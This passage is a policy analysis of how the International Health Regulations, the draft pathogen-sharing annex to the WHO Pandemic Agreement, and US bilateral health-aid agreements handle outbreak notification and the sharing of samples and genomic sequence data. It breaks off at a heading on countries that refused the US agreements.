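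In the preface to WHO's *Report of the Review Committee regarding amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2023), the chair, Patrick Amoth, and the vice-chair, Juan José Gómez Camacho, called for a full and open exchange of scientific data and an "equally fulsome" exchange of the benefits, and wrote that neither should be traded for the other. Both camps' proposals conflicted with this principle. The African Group would have made data sharing conditional on benefit sharing, while the American proposal for Article 6 would have required states to share data with no matching duty to share benefits. The principle would have required both duties, each binding even if the other was broken.

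The Committee's best-known phrase about bargaining, "take it or leave it", comes from its response to a separate proposal on Article 10. Under that article, WHO asks a government to verify reports WHO has received from other sources, and offers to help assess the risk. The United States proposed that an offer not accepted within 48 hours should count as refused. WHO would then have to share what it knew with other states immediately if the risk was serious enough. The Committee replied that verifying a report is technical work, which the rules should keep separate from "take it or leave it" offers of help. It feared that short deadlines would make the article punitive and damage trust, and noted that a government may need approval at several levels before it can answer.

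That advice was about WHO's offers of help, not about vaccines or money, so it isn't a ruling against the African Group. But the underlying worry also applies here, because a government that feels pressured over one thing may become less forthcoming about another.

The Committee gave similar advice on Article 8, which covers events that a state doesn't have to notify. Japan wanted to require states to consult WHO within 72 hours when they had too little information to complete the decision chart. The Committee thought a requirement might discourage states from mentioning events they would otherwise mention, and suggested the non-binding "should" instead. The Committee may be right that informal contact works better without a deadline, but it cited no figures on how often states consult WHO under Article 8, and noted that they seldom invoke the article explicitly.

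### The text adopted in June 2024

Sequence data remained divisive at the working group's fourth meeting, according to the Pink Sheet's *WHO Meeting Reveals Differences Over Sharing Of Genomic Data In Public Health Crises*. Third World Network's *WHO* (2024) reports that in February 2024 WHO's staff suggested deleting the main proposals on equity and financing, but the officials chairing the talks refused. Third World Network campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and its report reflects their side of the negotiations.

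By 26 April 2024, negotiators had agreed on Articles 6 and 7. Article 13, on access to health products, still had many brackets around disputed wording, according to Knowledge Ecology International's *WHO International Health Regulations* (2024), which describes a leaked draft of that date. The Assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June.

Negotiators had therefore settled the notification article about five weeks before the benefits. But the Assembly adopted all the amendments as a package, so developing countries could still have threatened to block everything if Article 13 failed. Negotiators may well have linked the two issues, even though the text contains no such link.

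The final wording is in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024).

| Article | What states had proposed | What the Assembly adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 3, principles | Equity, solidarity and different responsibilities for rich and poor states | Implementation "shall promote equity and solidarity" |
| 6(1), notification | A 48-hour limit for assessment | No new limit; WHO passes notifications to other competent organisations |
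| 6(2), follow-up information | A duty to share sequence data, or a statement that no such duty existed | Neither; the list is unchanged |
| 7, unusual events | Samples within a fixed number of hours | No change |
| 10, verification | Silence for 48 hours counts as refusing WHO's help | No such rule; WHO "should" share information after a refusal |
| 13, response | A new article on access to health products and know-how | New duties for WHO, and weaker ones for states, during emergencies |
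| 44 and 44 bis, assistance | A new financial mechanism for equity | A mechanism to coordinate funding |

Sequence data does not appear in Article 6 or Article 7. Berman and Sharma (2024), in *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)*, attribute the omission to continuing disagreement between the global north and south. They conclude that states could agree when the subject was not too contentious and no state had to accept strict enforcement. States left access to sequence data and the sharing of its benefits to the pandemic agreement.

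The amendments address equity elsewhere, in Article 13, which requires WHO to assess what health products countries need, publish the results, and help states expand production if they ask. If a state requests the technical file on a product, WHO must provide it within 30 days, but only if the manufacturer consents. States undertake to disclose relevant terms of their own research agreements "as appropriate", and to encourage companies to provide fair access. All their duties under this part of Article 13 are subject to applicable law and available resources.

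The new Coordinating Financial Mechanism can study funding gaps, tell states where money is available and seek voluntary contributions. The Assembly also allowed future agreements on pandemics to use the mechanism. Countries are not entitled to a particular sum, and sharing a genome does not increase what they receive.

### Does any benefit clause condition notification?

Phelan and Gostin write that the amendments do not alter the duty to notify WHO. The text supports this reading, since neither Article 13 nor Article 44 permits a state to delay notification.

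The order of events also makes it difficult for a government to make notification conditional on receiving its Article 13 benefits. WHO's new duties on health products begin only after the Director-General declares a PHEIC, and that decision normally depends on information from the country with the outbreak.

Article 3 now requires states to promote equity when they implement the Regulations, but it would be a stretch to read this as a right to withhold warnings from countries that had caused no unfairness. Phelan and Gostin treat equity and solidarity as principles for interpreting the whole instrument, but a general principle can help with an unclear word, and "shall notify" is clear. The Regulations also don't define equity or solidarity, as Berman and Sharma point out.

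### The case for each side

The main argument for sharing sequences unconditionally is that laboratories need the genome quickly to design a test, as they did in January 2020. Delay also hurts poor countries, including neighbours of the country with the outbreak, and these countries may be least able to sequence the pathogen themselves.

*Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing* reports a related argument from the head of the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers. He said that if China had followed the Nagoya Protocol with the COVID-19 sequence, it could have negotiated over access with one country after another. This is a good argument against separate contracts in an emergency, but a much weaker one against the common mechanism with standard terms that the African Group wanted. Drug companies also have an obvious interest in free access.

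Supporters of the African Group can reply that a state can ask for a sample back or refuse to send another, but it can't recall a sequence file that thousands of people have copied. If the Regulations had required states to hand over sequences in 2024, developing countries would have entered the remaining talks on benefits with much less to offer. The promises in Article 13 are a poor substitute, because they mostly bind WHO, which doesn't make vaccines. Phelan and Gostin argue that the older Regulations put notification first and neglected access to health products, which favoured rich states.

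The African Group's paragraph would have let anyone keep sharing. South Africa could have reported Omicron as it did, and laboratories could have uploaded genomes. But a government inclined to secrecy would have gained a respectable legal reason to wait. The annex on pathogen sharing is unfinished as of December 2026, so two and a half years after the amendments, the Regulations would still not have required anyone to share sequences.

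The case for unconditional sharing is stronger for the first genome of a new outbreak, because laboratories need it within days and no negotiation over vaccines is likely to finish that quickly. Still, the developing countries had good reason to refuse a binding duty on data in exchange for promises "subject to available resources". Two firm duties, as Amoth and Gómez Camacho proposed, would have met both concerns, but states were not ready to accept either.

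### Is a genome already public health information?

The states' failure to add sequence data to Article 6(2) does not settle whether the article already covers it. As Fidler noted in 2008, the Regulations do not define "public health information", so lawyers must start from the ordinary meaning of the words.

On that basis, the case for including genomes is fairly good. A sequence consists of facts about a pathogen, and a government can email it to WHO. Article 6(2) already mentions laboratory results, and a genome is the result of laboratory work. The article's list is open-ended, so genomes aren't excluded just because they aren't mentioned. Sequencing a genome can be the quickest way to identify the cause of an outbreak, which is close to the purpose of the Regulations.

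The main evidence against this reading is that several governments asked to add sequence data during the negotiations, which would have been unnecessary if they were sure the duty already existed. The Review Committee described these proposals as *introducing* an obligation, whereas it described the 48-hour limit as repeating an existing one. Phelan and Gostin also list access to sequence data among the subjects missing from the amended Regulations.

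This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because governments sometimes propose amendments to clarify an existing duty. Another EU proposal for Article 6 would have confirmed that the rules on personal data applied to notifications, and the Committee replied that they already did. The African Group's paragraph is also ambiguous evidence. If everyone had agreed that the Regulations required no sequence data, there would have been less need to write it down, and the Assembly adopted neither that statement nor the duty.

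The wider reading seems better for a genome that a government already holds, though a state could make a serious argument against it. Under that reading, Chinese officials should have sent WHO the finished genome soon after their briefing on 3 January 2020. An express duty to share sequence data would have made that breach easier to point out. It probably would not have led to an earlier release, because the National Health Commission was also withholding case data that Article 6(2) plainly covered.

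Even under the wider reading, a state would have to send the genome to WHO but not publish it. WHO could use it to assess the risk and pass it in confidence to other governments that needed it for their response, but Article 6 would give a vaccine company no right to a copy. So a state could meet its duty to WHO and still try to negotiate over commercial use until someone else sequenced the virus. In 2027 the Assembly is due to review how the amended Regulations are working, and it could settle the question then.

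## The Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex on pathogen sharing

Governments left sequence data out of the International Health Regulations in 2024 and addressed it in a new treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. Article 12 provides for a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. Countries would share dangerous pathogens and their genomes through laboratories and databases that WHO recognises, and companies that use them would share vaccines, drugs, tests and money. Governments had not agreed on the annex that is supposed to settle how this works by December 2026, so the system doesn't exist yet and no state can sign the treaty.

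### What Article 12 offers

Article 12 puts the rapid sharing of samples and sequence data "on an equal footing" with the rapid and fair sharing of benefits (full text in The World and Japan Database, 2025). Negotiators had used the same phrase for influenza, and it is no clearer here. Article 12 doesn't settle what a state may do if it shares a virus and never receives the benefits.

Only one benefit is quantified, and it applies in a *pandemic emergency*, meaning a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting economies, or is at high risk of doing so. Each participating manufacturer must then give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of its vaccines, drugs and tests against the pathogen, as it produces them. It must donate at least 10 percent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 percent for WHO at "affordable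 prices". A company making 10 million doses a month would aim to set aside 2 million for WHO and donate at least 1 million of those.

These products go to countries according to public health risk and need, so a country gets no priority for having supplied the virus. This is good for outbreak reporting, because a minister can't get extra doses by withholding a warning. For a PHEIC that falls short of a pandemic emergency, as Zika probably would have, Article 12 calls for the annex to include only "options" on access to products.

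The weakness is that these duties apply only to "participating" companies, meaning those that sign a contract with WHO, and Article 12 doesn't oblige any company to sign. Most developing countries want to press companies to sign by denying access to the virus and its genome to any company without a contract. The negotiators have spent most of their time on this link between access and contracts.

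### Why no state can sign yet

Under Article 31 and the resolution adopting the Agreement (WHO, 2025), the Agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly has adopted the annex. The rule protects developing countries, which would otherwise have to accept the treaty's duties on surveillance before they knew what they would get under Article 12. But it delays the treaty's provisions on research, local production and supply chains, which don't depend on the annex. If a pandemic emergency comes first, the resolution urges states to follow the Agreement voluntarily.

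The resolution gave the drafting to an Intergovernmental Working Group (IGWG) open to all member states, with a deadline of May 2026. The Bureau, the officials who steer the talks, issued its first text in October 2025 and a heavily revised one on 9 March 2026. Third World Network called the March text "strikingly aligned" with the positions of the European Union and other developed countries. In May the Assembly extended the talks by a year. Writing for Third World Network in *WHA79*, Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) put much of the blame for the delay on developed countries' reluctance to accept a binding contract at the moment of access.

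The African Group and the EU presented rival designs for the annex in July, and in September negotiators turned to what a country must do after it detects a pathogen. Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the negotiating group's leadership for its ninth meeting (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The meeting, held from 2 to 13 November, ended without an agreed annex. According to WHO, governments reaffirmed that they want it ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027.

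### From detection to release

Third World Network reports that in September governments were close to agreeing on four steps, but not on whether any of them would be legally required.

| Step | What governments broadly accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The country identifies the pathogen and assesses the risk | Whether notice to WHO must wait for the assessment |
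| Notice | The country tells WHO | Whether it has 24 hours from identification |
| Release | Authorised laboratories or other bodies make samples and sequence data available | When, to whom and on what terms |
| Identifiers | Each sample and sequence carries a unique code | Whether users must also register by name |

Many countries, mainly developed ones, want states to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential, and then to release samples and sequence data on request. The EU reportedly fears that a country could find such a pathogen and tell nobody because it posed no active risk. Other governments reply that their scientists sometimes find new viruses in remote animal populations that pose no immediate danger to people. These governments want to assess the risk first and notify WHO only if the result justifies it.

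That is reasonable for a virus found in a bat cave, but the same condition would apply to one found in a hospital. It would also repeat the weakness of the Regulations, which let the state decide when its assessment is finished. Starting the 24 hours at identification would be stricter. If the company's discovery of the new coronavirus in Wuhan on 27 December 2019 had counted as identification, the limit would have expired six days before China briefed WHO. China could have answered that a private company's result wasn't official, so the annex would have to define whose identification counts. Negotiators could also set a limit of 24 hours for a pathogen found in people and a longer one for a pathogen found only in animals.

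A state also has to know that it has found a "pathogen with pandemic potential". By September the draft definition combined a list of known pathogens with criteria for new ones, but negotiators had not yet discussed the clauses that would contain them. Most developed countries want the definition to "include" these two groups, which leaves room for others. Many developing countries want it to be "comprised of" them, so that they know exactly what they must share. A laboratory may need days or weeks to find out whether a new virus meets the criteria. Notification under the Regulations avoids this problem because it can apply before anyone knows the cause.

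The identifiers should cause hardly any delay. According to Third World Network, delegations were clear that the originating laboratory or country should assign the identifier and later users should keep it. They had not agreed that an identifier could replace registration, because it shows where a sequence came from but not who downloaded it.

### A second duty to notify

The March text of the IGWG Bureau's *Draft Annex* (2026) shows where a 24-hour duty would fit. Under its section on access, a state that has identified a pathogen and made an initial national risk assessment "shall" send samples to a laboratory in a WHO-coordinated network, tell WHO that it has done so, upload sequence data and attach identifiers. It must do most of this "as soon as available", with no deadline in hours. The notice to WHO is about the samples, so a duty to report the pathogen itself would be a new item,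 most naturally placed at the top of the list.

The duty would then belong to one of the annex's two "pillars"; the other is benefits. The draft brings all elements of the system into operation at the same time, as Article 12 requires, so a state's duty to notify WHO within 24 hours would begin only when the contracts and other benefits were ready. Governments also treat the duty as part of the exchange. One delegate from a developing country told Third World Network that while developed countries reject access contracts and benefits at an early stage, "we will not be able to take obligations" to share samples and sequences.

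The annex would not change the duty to notify under the Regulations, which would apply even if no company had signed anything. It would add most in the case of the bat-cave virus, which might not get the two "yes" answers that require notification under the Regulations' decision chart.

A government would have a weak case for delaying its warning on the ground that the annex is the more specific rule for pandemic pathogens and the annex's risk assessment therefore comes first. Under the general law of treaties, a later agreement displaces an earlier one only where the two conflict, and a state can comply with both by meeting whichever deadline comes first. The government would also still owe the warning to countries that had joined the Regulations but not the Agreement.

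Undelivered vaccines would not be a good excuse for breaking the annex's own duty to share pathogens either. A manufacturer that fails to supply its 20 percent breaks a contract with WHO, but no other state has necessarily done anything wrong.

The practical risk is greater. A health ministry with two notices to send to the same organisation may prepare them together and send neither until its lawyers have cleared both. After years of argument over what countries should get in return for notifying outbreaks and sharing pathogens, officials could also come to see a warning as a concession.

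An express clause could reduce this risk, but neither of the Bureau's two drafts has one. The October text, the IGWG Bureau's *Draft PABS Annex Text* (2025), required the system to be consistent with "applicable international law", and the March text requires each party to respect and comply with it. That phrase covers the Regulations, which are binding, but doesn't mention notification. Both drafts name the Regulations only in clauses about supplying health products.

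The rest of the treaty gives some protection. Article 4 requires parties to strengthen surveillance consistently with the Regulations, and the Assembly's resolution calls for "coherence and complementarity" between the two instruments. Article 24 covers the Agreement's relationship to other treaties. An early draft, printed in *Comparison Zero Draft WHO CA+ IHR proposed amendments* (2023), provided that the Agreement "shall not affect" duties under other instruments. It would still be worth adding a sentence to the annex confirming that notification under the Regulations never depends on a contract, a benefit or the annex's own risk assessment.

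The October draft shows how easily the two regimes can overlap. It defined the sequence information covered by the system to include "sufficiently detailed public health information" about the pathogen. The Regulations use the same words for what a state must send WHO unconditionally after notifying. Case counts and laboratory findings would therefore have become part of what users receive in return for benefits. The March draft is much better because it limits the definition to genomic information, but it keeps a separate duty to provide clinical and epidemiological information. A state would still owe WHO much of the information it must already provide unconditionally under the Regulations, this time under a treaty about exchange.

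### The African and European models

The two models have more in common than the debate suggests. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, existing databases and binding contracts, according to Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a briefing for the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. They differ on where samples and data should be held, on what conditions others may get them, and when a user begins to owe benefits.

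The African Group sets out its design in *The Federated Model* (2026). Each country keeps its sequence data on a national, regional or international server of its choice. WHO runs a central catalogue that shows what data exists and where, but holds no sequences. A scientist registers once, accepts a data access agreement and sends an analysis to the server, which runs it and returns only the results. The paper rules out any download of the raw sequence, even in an emergency, though Third World Network describes a less strict version in which the provider country can allow one. Physical samples can go to a reference laboratory once the recipient has accepted a standard transfer agreement. Manufacturers must also sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

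The EU's slides, *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), would let the provider country choose among green, orange and red routes. On the green route, users accept terms of use or a shipping agreement with no benefit-sharing conditions. On the orange route, they also commit to signing a benefit contract later. On the red route, they sign the contract first. Countries could also share outside the system under their own access laws. The African Group instead wants everything to go "exclusively" through the WHO system, according to Health Policy Watch's *African Countries Affirm Support for Multilateral Pandemic Agreement*, although the United States is pressing the group's members for separate deals.

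For a vaccine company, the differences look like this:

| Before access, the company must | Federated | Hybrid, green | Hybrid, orange | Hybrid, red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register by name | Yes | Depends on the database | Depends on the database | Depends on the database |
| Accept terms for sequence data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps only through the contract |
| Accept a transfer agreement for samples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps merged with the contract |
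| Sign a benefit contract with WHO | Yes | No | No, but it must promise to | Yes |
| Likely longest wait | The contract, if unsigned | The shipping agreement | The shipping agreement | The contract, if unsigned |

Neither proposal estimates how long all these steps would take. Registering and accepting terms online should take minutes, or perhaps days if someone has to check each user's identity. A standard transfer agreement could also be quick if the laboratory's lawyers had approved it in advance. Without that approval, it could easily take weeks, as legal clearance did in Brazil. A contract that commits a fifth of a company's output is a bigger decision, and negotiating one from scratch would probably take months.

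It therefore matters a great deal who has signed a contract before the outbreak. Suppose the national laboratory in the invented pneumonia outbreak finishes sequencing the genome three days after the ministry notifies WHO. Under the federated model, a company with a contract could analyse the genome that day, while one without a contract would have to wait, as it would under a red light. Under a green light, everyone could download the genome at once. Under an orange light, everyone could download it after promising to sign a contract.

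*The Federated Model* claims that queries return in 5 to 30 minutes and cites a European genomic network that runs across 22 countries. That time covers only the analysis, and a country's server may also require users to accept its own terms before they see results. The emergency procedure may be slower still. The paper says that faster authorisation would come "with COP approval", meaning approval by the Conference of the Parties, the body of all states in the treaty. If the parties had to approve the procedure in each emergency, they could lose days or weeks, which they could avoid by approving it in advance.

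The ban on downloads also has a technical problem, because the paper's design would let alignments and variant calls leave the server, and both can reveal the sequence. An alignment usually contains the sequence itself. Variant calls are lists of mutations, and a complete list is enough to rebuild the genome. The paper's claim that the design makes large-scale copying "structurally impossible" is therefore too strong. If the server withheld these results, laboratories would struggle to design tests and vaccines.

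Keeping data at home also lets a ministry that controls the only server cut off access for everyone. In January 2020, by contrast, the Shanghai team was able to release its genome sequence without official permission. The African Group has a fair reason for wanting this control, since a file can't be recalled once it is released, but the same control would also suit a government that wanted to hide an outbreak.

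The hybrid model is faster but weaker on benefits. Third World Network objects that the orange route sets no deadline for signing the contract and no penalty for failing to sign it. A deadline like the three-month one in the EU's own Regulation 511/2014 would be easy to add.

The green route is harder to fix. One country's choice affects the others, even though, as the slides correctly note, "no country is forced to share openly". If a virus has spread to five countries and four choose red but one chooses green, companies can get the virus from the one that chose green. A poor country that hopes for aid or scientific partnerships might also feel pressure to choose green.

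### Should benefits depend on access?

The case for linkage rests mainly on COVID-19. At the July meeting, the Caribbean Community said that small island states were the last to get vaccines, tests and drugs, even though countries had shared the virus and its sequences promptly. It blamed their low purchasing power and said that voluntary measures would not help them. Burkina Faso told the Assembly in May that the pandemic had exposed the limits of voluntary commitments, according to Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan.

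The African Group also argues that a company has the most reason to accept conditions before it has a product, when it still needs the virus, and that it can set the terms once it owns a patented vaccine that every government wants. The Group told the Assembly that delaying contracts until then is "procrastination".

The South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), from an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, also argues on legal grounds that the annex can't oblige states to share while leaving companies free to opt in. Namibia complained in May that access duties might be worded with "shall" and benefit duties with "options". Part of that complaint is about Article 12 itself, which already uses "options" for benefits during a PHEIC.

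This is good evidence that benefits need to be binding, but weaker evidence that they must depend on access to samples, because no one has tried binding companies in another way.

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a campaign group that works on access to medicines, proposes to do that. KEI opposes linkage even though it wants companies to share their products with poorer countries. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, its director, Love (2026), argues that access gives unreliable leverage because countries share pathogens in several ways and companies can find other sources. The Zika samples from Puerto Rico support this argument, and the diseases most likely to trigger the 20 percent rule are also the ones that spread most widely.

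Supporters of linkage can reply that the earliest samples are worth the most, because a company that waits for the virus to spread falls weeks behind its competitors. *The Federated Model* would close some of the gaps by making benefit-sharing apply whichever country supplied the data, and by allowing sequences only on recognised servers. Even so, a treaty can't stop a laboratory in a country that hasn't joined from sequencing virus samples from its own patients.

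Love also argues that linkage hinders science, since researchers need to combine pathogen data freely with other data. The reply to this argument is stronger. GISAID requires users to register and accept terms, and laboratories still shared millions of COVID-19 genomes through it, so registration seems compatible with fast science. But GISAID lets users download sequences, and its record therefore doesn't show that scientists could work as well under the federated model.

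Another objection is that tracking use may be impractical. A vaccine designer may compare thousands of sequences from dozens of countries, and the finished product needn't contain an exact copy of any of them. WHO would have to prove that a company had used the system at all, perhaps against the company's denial. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing* that Algeria, speaking for the African Group and its allies, has asked for more work on products derived from shared sequences. The request suggests that they see the difficulty too.

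Under KEI's alternative, as Cullinan (2026) describes it in *Pandemic Talks*, governments would require any manufacturer seeking to register or sell pandemic products to show a binding agreement with WHO on access to them. The requirement would apply wherever the company got the virus, so a company that developed a vaccine using a sample from a patient in Belgium would owe the same share as one that used a South African sample.

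The rule has an obvious weakness, which is that regulators would have to enforce it during a pandemic. A government whose hospitals are full is unlikely to refuse a working vaccine because the maker hasn't signed with WHO. Governments could avoid that choice by requiring companies to sign years earlier, when they register their ordinary vaccines and tests. The countries with the largest markets would also have to adopt the rule, because otherwise a company could sell there first and put off signing. Many of those countries are now resisting binding contracts.

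Developing countries might therefore see KEI's plan as a request to give up their samples and trust rich countries' regulators. But they can keep some leverage by refusing to adopt the annex until it obliges governments to enforce benefit sharing at market authorisation. States would then negotiate the bargain once, before any outbreak. That seems better than leaving every laboratory and company to negotiate during one, and officials deciding whether to notify WHO wouldn't have to deal with the question of benefits.

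Drug companies have indicated they could accept something similar. NUS Centre for International Law's *Comments on PABS Systems INB 9* (2024) reports that their international federation wanted free access to pathogens and sequence data, separate from benefits, and in return would accept "mandatory commitments" to fair access. These included donating a share of production to low-income countries during a pandemic. Companies lose little by taking this negotiating position while no treaty is in force. Governments could test the offer by writing the commitments into the rules for selling a vaccine.

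## United States agreements that tie health aid to specimen sharing

The United States is not taking part in the talks on the pathogen-sharing annex. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO when he took office in January 2025. Since December 2025, his administration has been making deals with individual governments, mostly in Africa. It offers money for HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and other health programmes in exchange for early notice of outbreaks and, in many cases, samples. Indonesia, by contrast, bargained over viruses but never openly over notification.

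Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, lists 36 countries that signed agreements between 4 December 2025 and 8 October 2026 in its *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*. Many could not easily refuse, because the US administration had suspended foreign aid in January 2025. Health Policy Watch's *US Ties Global Health Aid to Data Sharing on Pathogens* described several African governments as desperate for funds after their HIV programmes stopped or shrank.

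Every deal has a memorandum of understanding that sets out the aid and the targets, usually until the end of 2030. Some countries have also signed a separate specimen-sharing agreement. *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (Bass, Whiteman and Maybarduk, 2026) counts at least eleven such countries, including Nigeria, Uganda, Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC).

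The two documents have different legal force. The template for the first, the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Understanding*, creates no legal rights or obligations for either side. The specimen agreements are binding, and the U.S. State Department (2026) lists those with Eswatini and Ethiopia among its international agreements in force. A partner can therefore be legally required to share samples without having a legal right to the aid.

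### The model specimen agreement

The U.S. Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* covers specimens, sequence data and "any other associated data" on new and emerging diseases with epidemic or pandemic potential. The partner has five days from a U.S. request to "initiate" sharing, unless the two agree on another timetable. Booking a courier might count as initiating. This is sensible, because a live virus from a remote hospital would be unlikely to reach Atlanta in five days.

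The United States can also ask the partner to put sequence data in a public database instead of sending specimens. Bass and colleagues suggest that partners could avoid bilateral transfers by doing this every time, but under the model text the United States makes this choice, so a partner could only propose it.

The next clause lets the US government pass the material to up to ten American companies, universities or other nongovernmental bodies that can help develop tests, vaccines or drugs. It's unclear whether the limit is ten in total or ten for each specimen. The United States doesn't have to tell the partner who receives the material, and the recipients don't have to promise anyone a share of the benefits.

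In return, if someone develops a product "primarily" from the partner's specimens, the United States must rank the partner's requests for it immediately behind American domestic need. The United States must also make its best efforts to supply the product at or below the price it pays itself. Both duties depend on available funds.

Meeting domestic need could take a long time in a pandemic. If a factory made 50 million doses a month and the United States wanted two doses for each of its roughly 340 million people, the partner would wait more than thirteen months. The word "primarily" is another weakness. Bass and colleagues point out that many products combine material from several countries, so the United States could argue that no single country's specimens were the main source.

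Each side also affirms that taking part in any multilateral arrangement on access and benefit-sharing "shall not prejudice its compliance" with the agreement. A partner can still share with WHO as well. But if the PABS annex required countries to share only through WHO's system, as the African Group wants, the partner would have to violate either the annex or its agreement with the United States.

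If a partner fails to share specimens, the United States may change the planned aid, end the memorandum or terminate the specimen agreement. The aid at risk includes HIV drugs and health workers' salaries, which are unrelated to the specimens. The Human Rights Watch press release *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (allAfrica, 2026) gives five-year totals ranging from $124 million for Liberia to $1.8 billion for Nigeria.

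The model specimen agreement runs for 25 years, which drew much of the early criticism, but a partner could leave much sooner. Either side can terminate it with a year's notice once the aid memorandum has ended. Before that, a partner would have to give up the aid to leave. The United States may keep using whatever it has already received.

### Five days from detection or from a request

The template memorandum describes a future specimen agreement under which partners would provide specimens within five days of *detection*. Officials wrote that description while they were still drafting the agreement. In the model text, the deadline runs from a *request*, as it does in the binding agreements with Nigeria and Mozambique.

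If the five days start at detection, the partner country must send specimens without being asked, so the shipment also notifies the United States of the outbreak. If they start only when the United States requests specimens, it must first learn of the outbreak some other way.

Suppose a laboratory detects a dangerous virus on day 0, and the United States requests specimens as soon as the ministry reports it. If the ministry reports the virus on day 1, sharing must begin by day 6, only a day later than under the detection rule. If the ministry waits until day 20, sharing need not begin until day 25. A government that doesn't want to share its specimens therefore gains time by delaying its report.

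Under the International Health Regulations, governments have no such reason to stay silent, because notifying WHO doesn't start a deadline for sending samples. Starting the deadline at detection would remove the problem, but partners would then have to ship specimens that the United States might not want. They could also dispute when detection occurred.

### Paying for the warning

The memoranda cover outbreak warnings. The template sets three targets, known as 7-1-7: detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the US government within one day of detection, and complete the first response within seven days of notification. If a country misses these targets, the United States "may substantially decrease or eliminate funding" for one or more areas of cooperation in later years. Selected countries can earn a bonus of up to one dollar per inhabitant if they meet all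 three targets in 2027 or 2028, along with others such as those for HIV treatment and vaccination.

The signed US memoranda with Uganda (2025), Cameroon (2026) and Burundi (2026) make outbreak notification part of a health aid deal. All three provide for notice to the US government within a day. This deadline is only a target in a non-binding document, but a ministry whose clinics depend on American money may well take it more seriously than the International Health Regulations, which have no penalty for late notification.

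Nigeria negotiated different wording. Under its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the United States, Nigeria notifies "the statutory body" within a day and consults the United States among other stakeholders. Funding still depends partly on performance, but the two governments must first review the causes of a failure together. Public Citizen's *Trump Administration Global Health Agreements*, which compares nine signed memoranda, found that several countries had brought the notification wording closer to WHO's rules.

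Under agreements that keep the template wording, the United States could learn of an outbreak well before WHO. In the hypothetical pneumonia outbreak from the first section, the province called the ministry at hour 12. If that call counted as detection, the ministry would have to notify the United States by hour 36, while its deadline for notifying WHO was hour 84. The duty to notify the United States also covers more events, because it applies to any "infectious disease outbreak" without requiring two "yes" answers on a decision chart.

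The memoranda don't remove a partner's duty to notify WHO. But the template's confidentiality clause bars the United States from passing on what it receives without the partner's written consent, unless the law requires it. Neighbouring countries might therefore not hear about a warning that reached Washington within a day.

Paying for prompt reports could still help by offsetting what a country loses when it reports an outbreak. But the template also penalises late detection. According to Nigeria's memorandum, only 33 percent of the country's public health events in 2025 met all three targets. A ministry that discovers an outbreak three weeks after it began has already missed the detection target, and reporting the outbreak puts that failure on record. If the ministry keeps quiet, the United States may never find out, since its audits can cover at most 5 percent of facilities and programmes.

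A funding cut could also reduce disease surveillance, and the country would then probably detect its next outbreak even later. Under Uganda's memorandum, the United States plans to pay $500,000 into an emergency account within seven days of an outbreak, on top of an initial contribution of up to the same amount. This is a better approach because it gives the ministry a reason to report even when it has detected the outbreak late.

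### What Nigeria, Mozambique and Uganda changed

The State Department has published the signed specimen agreements with Nigeria (*Specimen Sharing Agreement*, 2025) and Mozambique (*Specimen Sharing Agreement*, 2025), which entered into force in January 2026.

| Term | Model text | Nigeria | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of sharing | Five days from a request | Five days from a request | Eight working days from a request, after national approval |
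| American recipients | Up to ten, with no notice to the partner | No limit, but written notice | No limit, but written notice |
| Access to products | Immediately behind US domestic need | "Priority access", with no stated rank | Immediately behind US domestic need |
| Cost | Best efforts to match or beat the US price | Help with donations, if necessary using Nigeria's aid money | As in the model; Mozambique may use its aid money |
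| Law on handling specimens | US law | Relevant domestic laws | Relevant domestic laws |
| Before the US imposes a penalty | No consultation required | Good-faith consultation | Good-faith consultation; termination is a last resort |
| Duration | 25 years | Five years, renewable for five | Five years |

Written notice lets a government find out which companies have its virus and approach them about benefits. But both countries got this notice in a text that also dropped the limit of ten recipients. Nigeria gained acknowledgement in publications and a promise of relevant findings, but lost the model agreement's price commitment. Any "donation" may also come out of aid Nigeria was already due to receive.

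Mozambique's national approval is the strongest safeguard, because its ethics, biosafety and security authority must agree before anything leaves the country, though it may not withhold approval unreasonably. Nigeria's memorandum also provides for case-by-case approval by a committee on data and specimens. The binding agreement doesn't mention the committee, so Nigeria could be in breach if the committee refused a request.

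Uganda's memorandum allows specimen sharing only during an outbreak and only for dangerous pathogens that could spread across borders. It also limits the specimen agreement to five years unless the two governments extend it. Bass and colleagues report that the specimen agreement requires notice of transfers and acknowledgement in publications, and has the United States facilitate access to products "proportional to country needs". That standard is better than access only after American demand is met, though it still doesn't guarantee a quantity.

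Every country whose terms Public Citizen could check had shortened the 25-year period. Lesotho weakened the penalties most, removing the consequences of failing to share from its memorandum. Eswatini accepted more of the model agreement, and its *Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025) keeps the clause that applies US law to the handling of specimens.

### Countries that refused

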